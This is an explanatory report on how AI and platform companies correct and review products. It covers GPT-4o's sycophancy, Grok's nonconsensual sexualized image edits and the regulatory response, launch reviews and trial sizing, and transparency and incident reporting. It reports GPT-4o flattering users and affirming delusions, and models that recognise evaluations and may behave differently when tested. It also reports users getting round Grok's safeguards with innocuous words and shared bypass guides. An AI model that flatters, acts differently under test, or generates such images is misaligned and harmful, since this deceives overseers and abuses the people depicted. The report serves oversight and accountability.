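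The slower correction was GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August. It flattered users less and challenged their delusions. OpenAI took more than four months to correct the fault, measured from the release of GG rather than HH, and for part of that time it wasn't looking for distress among users.

OpenAI also changed its launch process. It now treats a model's personality, reliability and tendency to deceive or invent facts as possible reasons to block a launch, and it has committed to blocking launches based on testers' judgment even when A/B test results are good. It also promised better tests. Because it hadn't announced the April update in advance, it promised more notice of changes, including known limitations. The commitment about testers matters most because experienced people may notice faults that no test covers yet, including those that a new sycophancy test would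 miss.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well OpenAI has kept its promises to fix sycophancy in GPT‑4o. Georgetown Law found that, as of July 2025, OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged an independent check of them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists changes to training and system prompts among its planned fixes. Georgetown Law points out that no single setting controls sycophancy, which arises from training data, reward signals and the conversation itself.

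### Grok's image editing

xAI, the developer of Grok, offers it in three places: as a chatbot inside X, as an account on X called @Grok that answers users in public, and as a separate app and website. This arrangement mattered in the winter of 2025–26, because a restriction on one version often left the others as they were.

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes how Grok's image editing feature developed. From about April 2025, users could ask @Grok to edit images. In July, xAI introduced Grok Imagine, a better image model that more reliably kept a person's face recognizable. On December 23 and 24, X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on the platform, including other people's.

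Users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs. The companies said that "adversarial users" got around the safeguards with innocent words such as "paint" and "floss." The companies learned of the problem on December 28 and began investigating, and the @Grok account posted an apology for a sexualized image of two young girls.

On December 31, Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that @Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. @Grok's replies in public threads are public by default, so both strangers and the women pictured could see the images.

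### How many images there were

Four groups counted the images independently, each in its own way.

| Who counted | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, a European nonprofit | December 25 – January 1 | Over 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal attire, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger |
| Genevieve Oh, a researcher | 24 hours in early January | Images that @Grok posted | About 6,700 sexualized images an hour, or 85% of the total |
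| The New York Times | December 31 – January 8 | AI models applied to 525,000 images, with some checked by hand | At least 1.8 million sexualized images of women (41%) |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 – January 8 | Random sample of 20,000 images | About 3 million sexualized images (65%), some 23,000 of them of children |

AI Forensics published the first of these, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), on January 5. Fortune (2026) reported Oh's count and added that the five other leading websites for such images averaged 79 new ones an hour.

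The percentages differ partly because the two counts used different definitions. The Times counted only women, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) included men and children and treated swimwear as revealing clothing. CCDH also didn't see the prompts or the original pictures. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* explains that CCDH therefore couldn't tell how many images were edits of real photographs, or whether the people in them had consented.

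The figure for children is the least certain. CCDH found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and scaled that up to an estimate of 23,000. Sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and not all of those images would necessarily be illegal. Still, even the lowest of these figures means a very large number of people were abused, and in all four counts sexualized images made up a big share of what @Grok produced.

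### The restrictions, one after another

X first restricted @Grok's image generation on January 8 or 9 (sources differ), limiting it to paying users. Conger and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the number of images. But paying users could still undress people in images, and the web version continued to produce sexual images for free, according to Futurism. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that critics called the paid-only limit "insulting to victims."

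On January 14, X announced that nobody, paying or not, could use @Grok to put real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. It also added blocks in places where such images are illegal. After that, @Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis, but it still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions didn't cover Grok's app or website.

The companies noticed the problem within about five days of adding the button. They then took 11 days to impose the first limit and 17 to impose the second. A paid-only limit needs little engineering, so they probably spent most of the 11 days deciding. By the Times' lower estimate, @Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualized images of women a day. A limit before New Year's Eve might have prevented most of them. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, which may also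 have slowed the response.

### Whether the restrictions worked

The restrictions made a substantial difference on X itself. AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in close to 10% of the images it sampled on January 13 and 14, down from 53%. Most of that drop came before the second restriction, so the paid-only limit seems to have had a large effect despite the criticism.

Elsewhere they did much less. In *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, Desmarais (2026) reported an analysis of user-generated Grok content from mid-January, the overwhelming majority of which showed nudity or sexual activity.

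The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a more controlled test by nine Reuters reporters. They gave the Grok chatbot photographs of themselves and each other fully clothed, and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions. They often told it that the person pictured had not consented.

| Dates | Requests | Sexualized images produced |
|---|---|---|
| January 14–16 | 55 | 45 (82%) |
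| January 27–28 | 43 | 29 (67%) |

In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. One reporter told Grok that the colleague in the photograph had been abused as a child, and Grok still produced the images. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests, so the safeguard was technically possible. The reporters didn't ask for full nudity, so the test doesn't show how Grok would have handled that. The difference between the two rounds is small enough to be due to chance. xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies" when asked for comment.

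In June, WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, and people were openly sharing guides to getting around the restrictions, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). xAI removed the images that WIRED had identified (IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*), but removing known images does not prevent users from generating new ones.

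### What the regulators have done

Indonesia and Malaysia gave the fastest and bluntest official response by blocking Grok in January, as Lawfare reports, before X announced its second restriction. Other authorities opened investigations, which have progressed much more slowly than the product has changed.

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation of X on January 12. The case was still open, with no finding, when Ofcom last updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on October 14. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. While gathering evidence, Ofcom discovered that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age. X fixed this at once, and Ofcom then narrowed the case to illegal content. The investigation has therefore led X to correct one problem, but not the one that prompted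 it. Ofcom has also said that the law's coverage of AI chatbots is limited.

The European Commission began investigating X over Grok on January 26 and had reached no outcome by December 3. Ireland's data protection regulator opened a separate privacy inquiry in February (Chan, 2026, *Musk's Grok chatbot faces EU privacy investigation over sexualized deepfake images*).

Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, has gone furthest. In June he found that X and xAI had broken privacy law by using people's images for sexualized deepfakes without valid consent. The companies argued that users were responsible because they wrote the prompts. Dufresne disagreed because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. He accepted that they had since added several layers of safeguards, but found they hadn't shown that these worked, and he left the complaint unresolved.

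Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, found that Grok generates explicit deepfakes without valid consent, and he recommended suspending its image tool until better protection was in place. The companies behind X and Grok disputed his findings and said they were taking all reasonable steps to prevent such images (JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026)). Dufresne can't impose fines or order a suspension without going to court. "I can't force them to do it," he said, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*.

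Courts may be the first to force xAI to correct Grok. In July, the British member of parliament Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). Late in the year, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which became the parent company of X and xAI in February. The states allege that the company failed to prevent the images while promoting its products as safe (Virginia Attorney General's Office, *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*). X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that child abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images have no place on their services. SpaceX estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market listing document, according to Clubic.

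The episode has also changed the law. Since December 2, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems for making nonconsensual sexual images or child abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Providers need adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection, before they can offer a system in the EU (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). A day into the ban, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible there (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026). One day is too short to judge the law, but the sites' continued availability shows that somebody still has to find each service and make it comply.

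### Why a correction may not hold

Banning an account doesn't always keep its user out. Jesse Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned the first, and the person behind the fake news in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts. Product restrictions have the same weakness if people can still reach the restricted feature another way, as they could when X restricted @Grok but not the app.

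Repairs can also cause new faults. The Gemini images that Google withdrew in 2024 resulted from an earlier repair. Image generators had tended to show mostly white people, so Google tuned Gemini to show a wider range of people, but did not exclude requests where that made no sense. Every retrained model therefore needs the full set of tests again, not only a test for the fault the retraining was meant to fix.

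A company may not be able to tell whether its repair worked. Dufresne's office asked how many harmful deepfakes Grok had made. X reported removing 126 posts after reports from users in Canada, but xAI replied that it had no reliable way to count the deepfakes made on Grok's separate app and website. Without that count, neither xAI nor a regulator can know the last term in the formula.

Commercial pressure can lead a company to undo a fix that works. GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o, but some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying users within days. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. One goal was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement,"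 but daily use doesn't show whether a model is helpful or flattering, because people return to useful products and also returned every day to HH, a flattering model.

X had a similar incentive. On January 6, while the images were spreading, its head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, and a company needs unusual discipline to restrict a feature during a record week. The announcement didn't mention the images, and we can't tell how much of the traffic they caused.

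Some harm can't be corrected. CCDH found that 29% of the sexualized images of children in its sample were still available on X on January 15. Nobody can count the copies of Grok's images that people downloaded or posted elsewhere. Hash matching can find many of those copies on services that use it, but removing a fake picture of a woman doesn't undo the harm of her colleagues having seen it.

Bad advice is even harder to take back, because a rollback changes only future answers. Someone who stopped taking medication after HH praised the decision might never learn that OpenAI had withdrawn the model. OpenAI could have notified everyone who used ChatGPT that weekend. Georgetown Law says it is still unclear whether and how the company informed them.

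## What review before launch catches and what it misses

Because some harm can't be undone, it matters how much a company can find before anyone uses the product. A thorough launch review has five steps:

1. Staff list the ways the product could hurt people, including uses it wasn't designed for.
2. Specialists try to make those harms happen.
3. They record how often they succeed.
4. Reviewers tell the product team what it must fix, and the specialists try again.
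5. A named person approves, delays or refuses the launch.

Suppose a video platform wants to let users send a private message to anyone who has commented on the same video. Reviewers would list the possible harms, including scams, harassment and adults contacting children. Testers could set up accounts for an imaginary 40-year-old and 14-year-old and try to send messages from the adult to the child. If 30 of 100 attempts succeed, reviewers might require the team to switch the feature off for minors. If 5 still succeed afterward, because some children have given a false age, somebody has to decide whether the feature can launch anyway.

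An AI provider can't list every conversation its model might have, so it tests by subject. Before releasing Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one (*System Card*, 2026). Anthropic therefore kept the biological safeguards from the previous version. The model was also better at hacking, so Anthropic set its classifiers to block some harmless requests rather than risk letting dangerous ones through.

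According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), several companies made similar decisions in 2025, adding safeguards to new models because testing couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Review works well for this sort of danger because experts already know what to look for and can test for it without exposing users to it.

### Who can stop a launch

Companies' procedures differ most at the last step.

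| Company | Main checks | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, until 2025 | Staff considered privacy, harm to minors, and the spread of misleading or toxic content | Risk reviewers had to approve |
| Meta, since 2025 | The product team answers a questionnaire, and software lists risks and requirements | Usually the product team, once it confirms that it has met the requirements |
| OpenAI | Skill tests, hands-on trials, safety evaluations, red teaming of the most advanced models, and a trial with some users | The chief executive or a delegate, under its 2025 framework for severe risks |
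| Anthropic | Tests for weapons, hacking, automated AI research, misbehavior by the model, and users' well-being | The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer," under its 2024 policy |

At OpenAI, an internal safety group advises on severe risks, and a board committee can reverse the chief executive's decision. So both AI companies give much of the power to someone who is also responsible for the company's commercial success. They also wrote their frameworks for catastrophic dangers such as weapons and large cyberattacks. The frameworks didn't cover flattery, so OpenAI could release a sycophantic version of GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts.

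Outside testers can make it harder for a company to overlook bad results, but the company generally chooses whether to invite them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.1 and agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated AI research was low. But Anthropic did not submit the model to the UK government's AI Security Institute. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

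### Meta's automated risk reviews

For years, risk reviewers had to approve anything new before it could reach Meta's billions of users. In spring 2025, Meta began automating the process. It planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, according to NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025), which drew on internal documents.

Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision" listing the risks and what to do about them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. People don't review projects by default, but they still review some, such as those with new risks.

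Meta said that it was automating only "low-risk decisions," that people would still handle "novel and complex issues," and that it was auditing the automated decisions. In a statement quoted in TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*, the company said it had invested more than $8 billion in its privacy program. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, told NPR that companies that want both speed and quality will need more AI, but that people still have to check it.

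Other former staff were more worried. One former executive said that faster launches with less scrutiny meant "you're creating higher risks." Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks.

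Automating 90% of reviews could be sensible if 90% of changes are trivial, such as a new button color. But the documents show that Meta was considering automation for reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Some decisions in these areas are low-risk, so Meta's defense could be accurate, but that depends on whether the software can recognize the risky ones. A questionnaire is poorly suited to this because a team that hasn't considered whether strangers could use a feature to contact children won't mention the risk unless there is a question about it.

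In October 2025, Business Insider and The New York Times reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organization as automation took over more of the work. Michel Protti, the executive in charge, told staff that the automated process was giving more accurate and reliable results. Outsiders could judge this claim better if Meta had people repeat a random sample of the automated reviews and published how often their conclusions differed from the automated ones.

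Meta's plans were different for the European Union, where its headquarters in Ireland would continue to oversee decisions about products and data. That oversight doesn't guarantee a good assessment. In its preliminary findings of December 2026, the European Commission alleges that Meta didn't sufficiently assess advertisements in which AI-generated public figures promote fraudulent investments.

### The duty to assess risk first

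Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires companies to assess systemic risks before they deploy a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, users' health, fundamental rights, elections and public security. Article 35 requires companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual revenue.

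The act applies these duties to services that the Commission has designated. To be designated, a service must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT was designated in August 2026 and has until the end of December to comply, according to The Brussels Times' *Stricter EU oversight targets ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under new legal powers* (2026).

A company must send the Commission its assessment but doesn't need permission to launch. The company is also the first to judge whether a function would have the "critical impact" that makes an assessment necessary, and the act doesn't define that term. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item." Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, so X had to assess it either way.

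### TikTok Lite

In April 2024, TikTok launched an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Adult users earned points for watching and liking videos, following creators and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for Amazon vouchers, PayPal gift cards or TikTok's own currency.

The Commission was concerned that the rewards could be addictive, and that children could get them because TikTok seemed to lack effective age checks. On April 17, it gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its risk assessment. TikTok missed the deadline. *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok* (Lacourt, 2024) explains that the Commission gave TikTok more time, but the assessment still didn't arrive. On April 22, the Commission opened formal proceedings and warned that it intended to suspend the program. Two days later, TikTok voluntarily suspended the program throughout the EU.

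That August, TikTok promised to withdraw the rewards program from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal. The Commission made both promises legally binding, so breaking either could lead directly to a fine. It then closed the case, 105 days after opening it, according to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024). This was the first case the Commission closed under the act. TikTok did not concede breaking the law (ABC News' *TikTok agrees to withdraw rewards feature after EU raised concerns*).

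The suspension came only seven days after the Commission's request. But the request came after the launch, so Article 34 hadn't prevented people from using an unassessed product, though it did give the Commission a quick way to stop one. The Commission didn't have to prove that the rewards were addictive, because TikTok hadn't produced the required risk assessment.

Judging the quality of an assessment takes far longer than checking whether one was filed. The Commission opened another case against TikTok in February 2024, partly about the design of its main feed, but issued preliminary findings on the feed's "rabbit hole effect" only in November 2026. TikTok had assessed the feed's risks, and Isola describes the dispute as one over whether that assessment was adequate. A company that files a poor assessment may therefore delay enforcement by years compared with one that files nothing. TikTok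 could also give up a rewards program in two countries much more easily than it could redesign the feed its whole business depends on.

Britain's Online Safety Act has a broader trigger, requiring a company to reassess the risk from illegal content before making "any significant change" to the design or operation of a service. If children are likely to use the service, the company must also reassess the risks to them. Small services have the same duty, so a hobby forum that wants to add private messages may need an assessment. As in the EU, the company can then launch without asking the regulator. Ofcom's investigation of X also covers whether the company reassessed its risks before making significant changes.

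### What testers don't see

A review can only test for harms that somebody has thought of. In November 2017, the fitness network Strava published a world map of its users' exercise routes. The map didn't include users' names or activities they had marked as private, so an ordinary privacy review might well have approved it. Two months later, a student noticed that it showed the outlines of military bases in places where soldiers were almost the only people using Strava.

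Some missed uses are easier to predict. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems. A complete list is hard to make because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. But a company that never starts a list can't fairly call every misuse it missed unforeseeable.

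Testers also see far fewer conversations than users have. As an invented example, suppose 200 testers behave like ordinary users and have 100 conversations each, and a serious failure occurs once in a million conversations. The chance that they see it is about 2%. If the public then has 100 million conversations a day, the failure will happen about 100 times a day. Skilled testers do better because they look for weak points, but they have to guess where those are.

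Testers differ from ordinary users in other ways. A professional pretending to be suicidal knows it is a pretense and can stop at any time. Staff at an American company may also test mostly in English. Testers tend to attack a model on purpose rather than trust it, as a lonely person might. OpenAI's method of replaying recent conversations with a new model reduces this problem because real users wrote the prompts, but it works less well for features that people haven't used yet.

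Some effects take too long to appear in a review before launch. An afternoon of hands-on testing could not have reproduced Allan Brooks's 300 hours with ChatGPT. A company can have another AI model play the user through thousands of messages, which might show a chatbot becoming steadily more agreeable. But a simulated user doesn't lose sleep or stop seeing friends, so a company has to study people for months to find out how months of use affect them.

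### Models that suspect a test

An AI model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's pre-release tests of models. In 96% of episodes in one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

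A model can consider that it may be in a test and still behave as it would with a real user. In its guidelines, Anthropic asks Claude to act as if the consequences may be real, though Claude may say that it suspects a test.

Anthropic's own tests suggest that Claude sometimes acts differently when it suspects it is being tested. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal workings, and a judge scored how strongly awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. The score was 6 or higher out of 10 in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), who reports these figures in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed. Suspicion might have made Claude safer, more reckless or just wordier.

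The direction and size of the effect determine how misleading a test is. If a model suspects a test in a share s of conversations, its overall rate of harmful behavior is

overall rate = s × rate when suspicious + (1 − s) × rate when not suspicious

Suppose a model behaves harmfully in 0.1% of conversations when it suspects it is being tested and in 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of tests, the tests will give a rate of about 0.3%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real conversations, the rate after launch will be about 4.5%, or 15 times as high. The 0.1%, 5% and 10% figures are invented. If suspicion didn't change the model's behavior, the tests would be accurate however often the model suspected it was being tested.

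Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before launch. More realistic tests should help, but a company can't be sure a test is realistic enough, because a model may detect a cue that its testers missed.

### Releasing a product in stages

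In a staged release, a company opens a product to larger and larger groups of users and checks it before each expansion. Early users have their own problems and habits, which testers can only imitate, and a fault hurts fewer people than it would after a full launch. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, so it could look for misuse before releasing the next.

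A company can also give different groups different versions of a product. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.1 to everyone but limits direct access to Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, to people and organizations it has vetted. Limiting access reduces the risk of misuse, but the company can't learn from vetted security researchers how the model would affect a distressed teenager.

The size of a trial determines which harms it can reveal. Suppose a new chatbot seriously harms 1 in 10,000 users. If p is the chance of harm to each user and n is the number of users, then

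chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/p, or 30,000 users.

| Users in the trial | Average number of cases | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 10 | more than 99.9% |

A trial with 1,000 users would probably end without any cases of harm, and the company might conclude that the chatbot was safe. If it then released the chatbot to 1 billion people, about 100,000 of them would be harmed. A trial with 30,000 users would harm about three people, which is still real harm but much less.

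The company also has to recognize a case when it happens. Suppose one of the three people stops taking a prescribed medicine because the chatbot encouraged it. The company's records might show only a long, friendly conversation with a thumbs-up at the end. If the company detects one case in five, it needs about 150,000 trial users for a 95% chance of detecting at least one.

Even then, staff may not know whether the chatbot was responsible, since some people stop taking their medicine anyway. The company needs a comparison group that uses the old version. Suppose 1 in 10,000 people in that group stop during the trial, and the new version doubles the rate to 2 in 10,000. The number of users needed in each group is roughly

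n = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The answer is about 235,000 users in each group, even if the company notices every case. A trial large enough to produce one case is therefore far too small to show that the product caused it.

A two-week trial will miss a harm that takes three months to develop, no matter how many users take part. But OpenAI updated GPT-4o about every ten weeks, so a three-month trial of each version would have run past the next release. A company that won't wait that long can still keep a few hundred thousand users on the old version for several months after everyone else has moved to the new one. Comparing the two groups could reveal a slow harm that nobody had reported, though too late to protect the first people harmed.

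## How outsiders check whether monitoring works

A company that monitors its own product holds nearly all the evidence, decides what to measure and benefits when the results look good. Its figures can still be accurate, and some are unflattering, such as the rise in violent content on Facebook that Meta published. But a company can stop publishing a measure when the results get worse, or change its method so that nobody can compare one year with the next.

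Outsiders can test the products themselves and read what companies disclose. They usually need a company's permission, or a law that compels access, to see its internal records.

### Transparency reports

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish a transparency report every six months. Each report must cover the notices the platform received and how quickly it acted on them, the moderation it did on its own initiative, users' complaints and how often it reversed a decision, and the estimated error rate of its automated tools. Platforms now use a common template, which makes the reports easier to compare. Platforms must also submit their reasons for each removal or restriction to a public database.

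These reports mostly count the company's own actions. The act doesn't require an estimate of prevalence, so a platform can comply fully without disclosing how much harmful material people still see.

AI providers publish much less. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 620 government requests for user data other than content and 146 requests for content, along with emergency requests and reports to NCMEC. The number of NCMEC reports is not a count of offenders or images, because OpenAI may send several reports about the same user or image and counts follow-up reports too.

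Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, proposed fuller reports in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argued that a company could estimate how often each kind of harm occurs from a small sample of conversations. Software could pick out the conversations about medicine, for instance, and a doctor could check the answers. They expected companies to object to the cost of experts, the risk to their reputation and the loss of valuable data about how people use AI. They answered the objection about reputation by saying that the public needs these reports to find out which companies are doing badly.

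OpenAI has promised something closer to this, though it only partly matches the essay's list. Its first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026, and a new edition will follow every six months. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a report on violence prevention, and OpenAI says it will also cover other community safety issues.

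| What Narayanan and Kapoor want for each harm | What OpenAI has promised |
|---|---|
| A definition, and how the company detects it | How OpenAI trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to problems |
| How often it occurs | "Relevant data," with no measures named |
| How well the company enforces its rules | Findings on how effective its safeguards are, with no commitment to error rates |
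| What the company does to prevent it, and how well that works | New safeguards and policy changes, with anonymized examples |

Rijo points out that OpenAI has not committed to publishing the number of accounts it bans, the number of chats it ends or the error rate of its age prediction. It has promised "meaningful findings," but OpenAI will decide which findings qualify. The fixed schedule is still useful, because readers will notice if a figure from one edition is missing from the next. But readers can't compare the first edition with an earlier one, and the announcement doesn't provide for anyone outside OpenAI to check the numbers.

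European law may soon require more reporting. ChatGPT's duties as a very large search engine begin at the end of December, and its first six-monthly report should follow within two months.

Voluntary reports can also give very little detail. For example, the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a questionnaire for AI developers, includes a question about whether the organization uses incident reports to help identify risks, and OpenAI's answer is just "yes."

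### Reports of serious incidents

Some laws require companies to report serious incidents to a regulator within days. AI rules differ most in what counts as an incident.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What they report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to the authority of the country where the incident happened | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights | 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread violation | Almost no effect until December 2027, because the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems |
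| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories with the most capable models, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Much the same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for most other serious harm | The code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duty to report has applied since August 2025 |
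| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models (the largest models), to the state's Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incidents," mainly catastrophic harm, stolen models that cause injury, and loss of control | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to a new state office | Similar to California | 72 hours | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

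High-risk systems under the AI Act include some medical devices and software for screening job applicants. A general chatbot usually doesn't count as high-risk, so Article 73 would rarely apply to ChatGPT even without the postponement.

The code of practice matters more for chatbots. It sets out one way to comply with Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay." OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with Article 55 if it offers such a model in the EU. The Commission has been able to enforce that duty since August 2026.

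Suppose a user in France dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot. Under the code, the provider must report the death within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, if it finds or reasonably suspects that the model contributed. A provider that doesn't investigate such deaths will therefore have few to report. The provider is also the first to judge whether its model contributed, and it has a legal interest in the answer. OpenAI, for example, denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death.

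This case would fall outside California's definition of a catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, the risk must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in specified ways such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Even the Tumbler Ridge shooting killed or seriously injured fewer than 50 people. Officials can learn through SB 53 about a dangerous loss of control at an AI company, but not how well the company detects users in distress.

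The public learns little from any of these reports. The EU treats them as confidential, and California will publish only anonymized annual summaries, starting in 2027. From July 2027, California's separate law on companion chatbots will also require operators to report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, and that number will be public. It could rise because more users are in crisis or because the chatbot has become better at recognizing them, so it will be hard to interpret without other data.

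### Outside auditors

An auditor can inspect records that a company doesn't publish. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year and to give the auditors access to data and premises. Auditors will criticize a company that pays them, as shown by their many negative opinions on how companies answer notices. Vague duties, such as taking "reasonable" measures against a risk, are harder to audit because the company supplies the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance.

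The United States is trying voluntary outside audits. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on AI with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check. The companies could also abandon the accord. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues for binding duties instead, partly because companies kept only half of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. The group campaigns for regulation, but its concern about voluntary promises applies to the new accord.

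OpenAI has also begun letting outside researchers work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will assess OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and how well its models follow their intended aims. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Researchers inside the company can discover that a monitoring system ignores certain conversations, which no outside test could show. But OpenAI chose the organizations, and the pilot gives the public no right to continued access.

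### A test of ChatGPT's parental alerts

People outside a company can test a product by using it. They see the answers, warnings and bans, but not whether their messages set off a flag that staff later dismissed. Parental alerts are an exception, because the parent receives the result of the monitoring.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026, promising better protection and more alerts for parents. A report by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), compares more than 4,000 prompts, about half from before the launch and half from after it. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor.

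| Share of answers to those 201 prompts that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is a difference of about six prompts and could be chance. Hotline referrals fell more, and on depression prompts they fell from 63% to 3%. Reviewers found many of the answers clinically sound, and ChatGPT reliably refused sexual role-play. The institute still rated it an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

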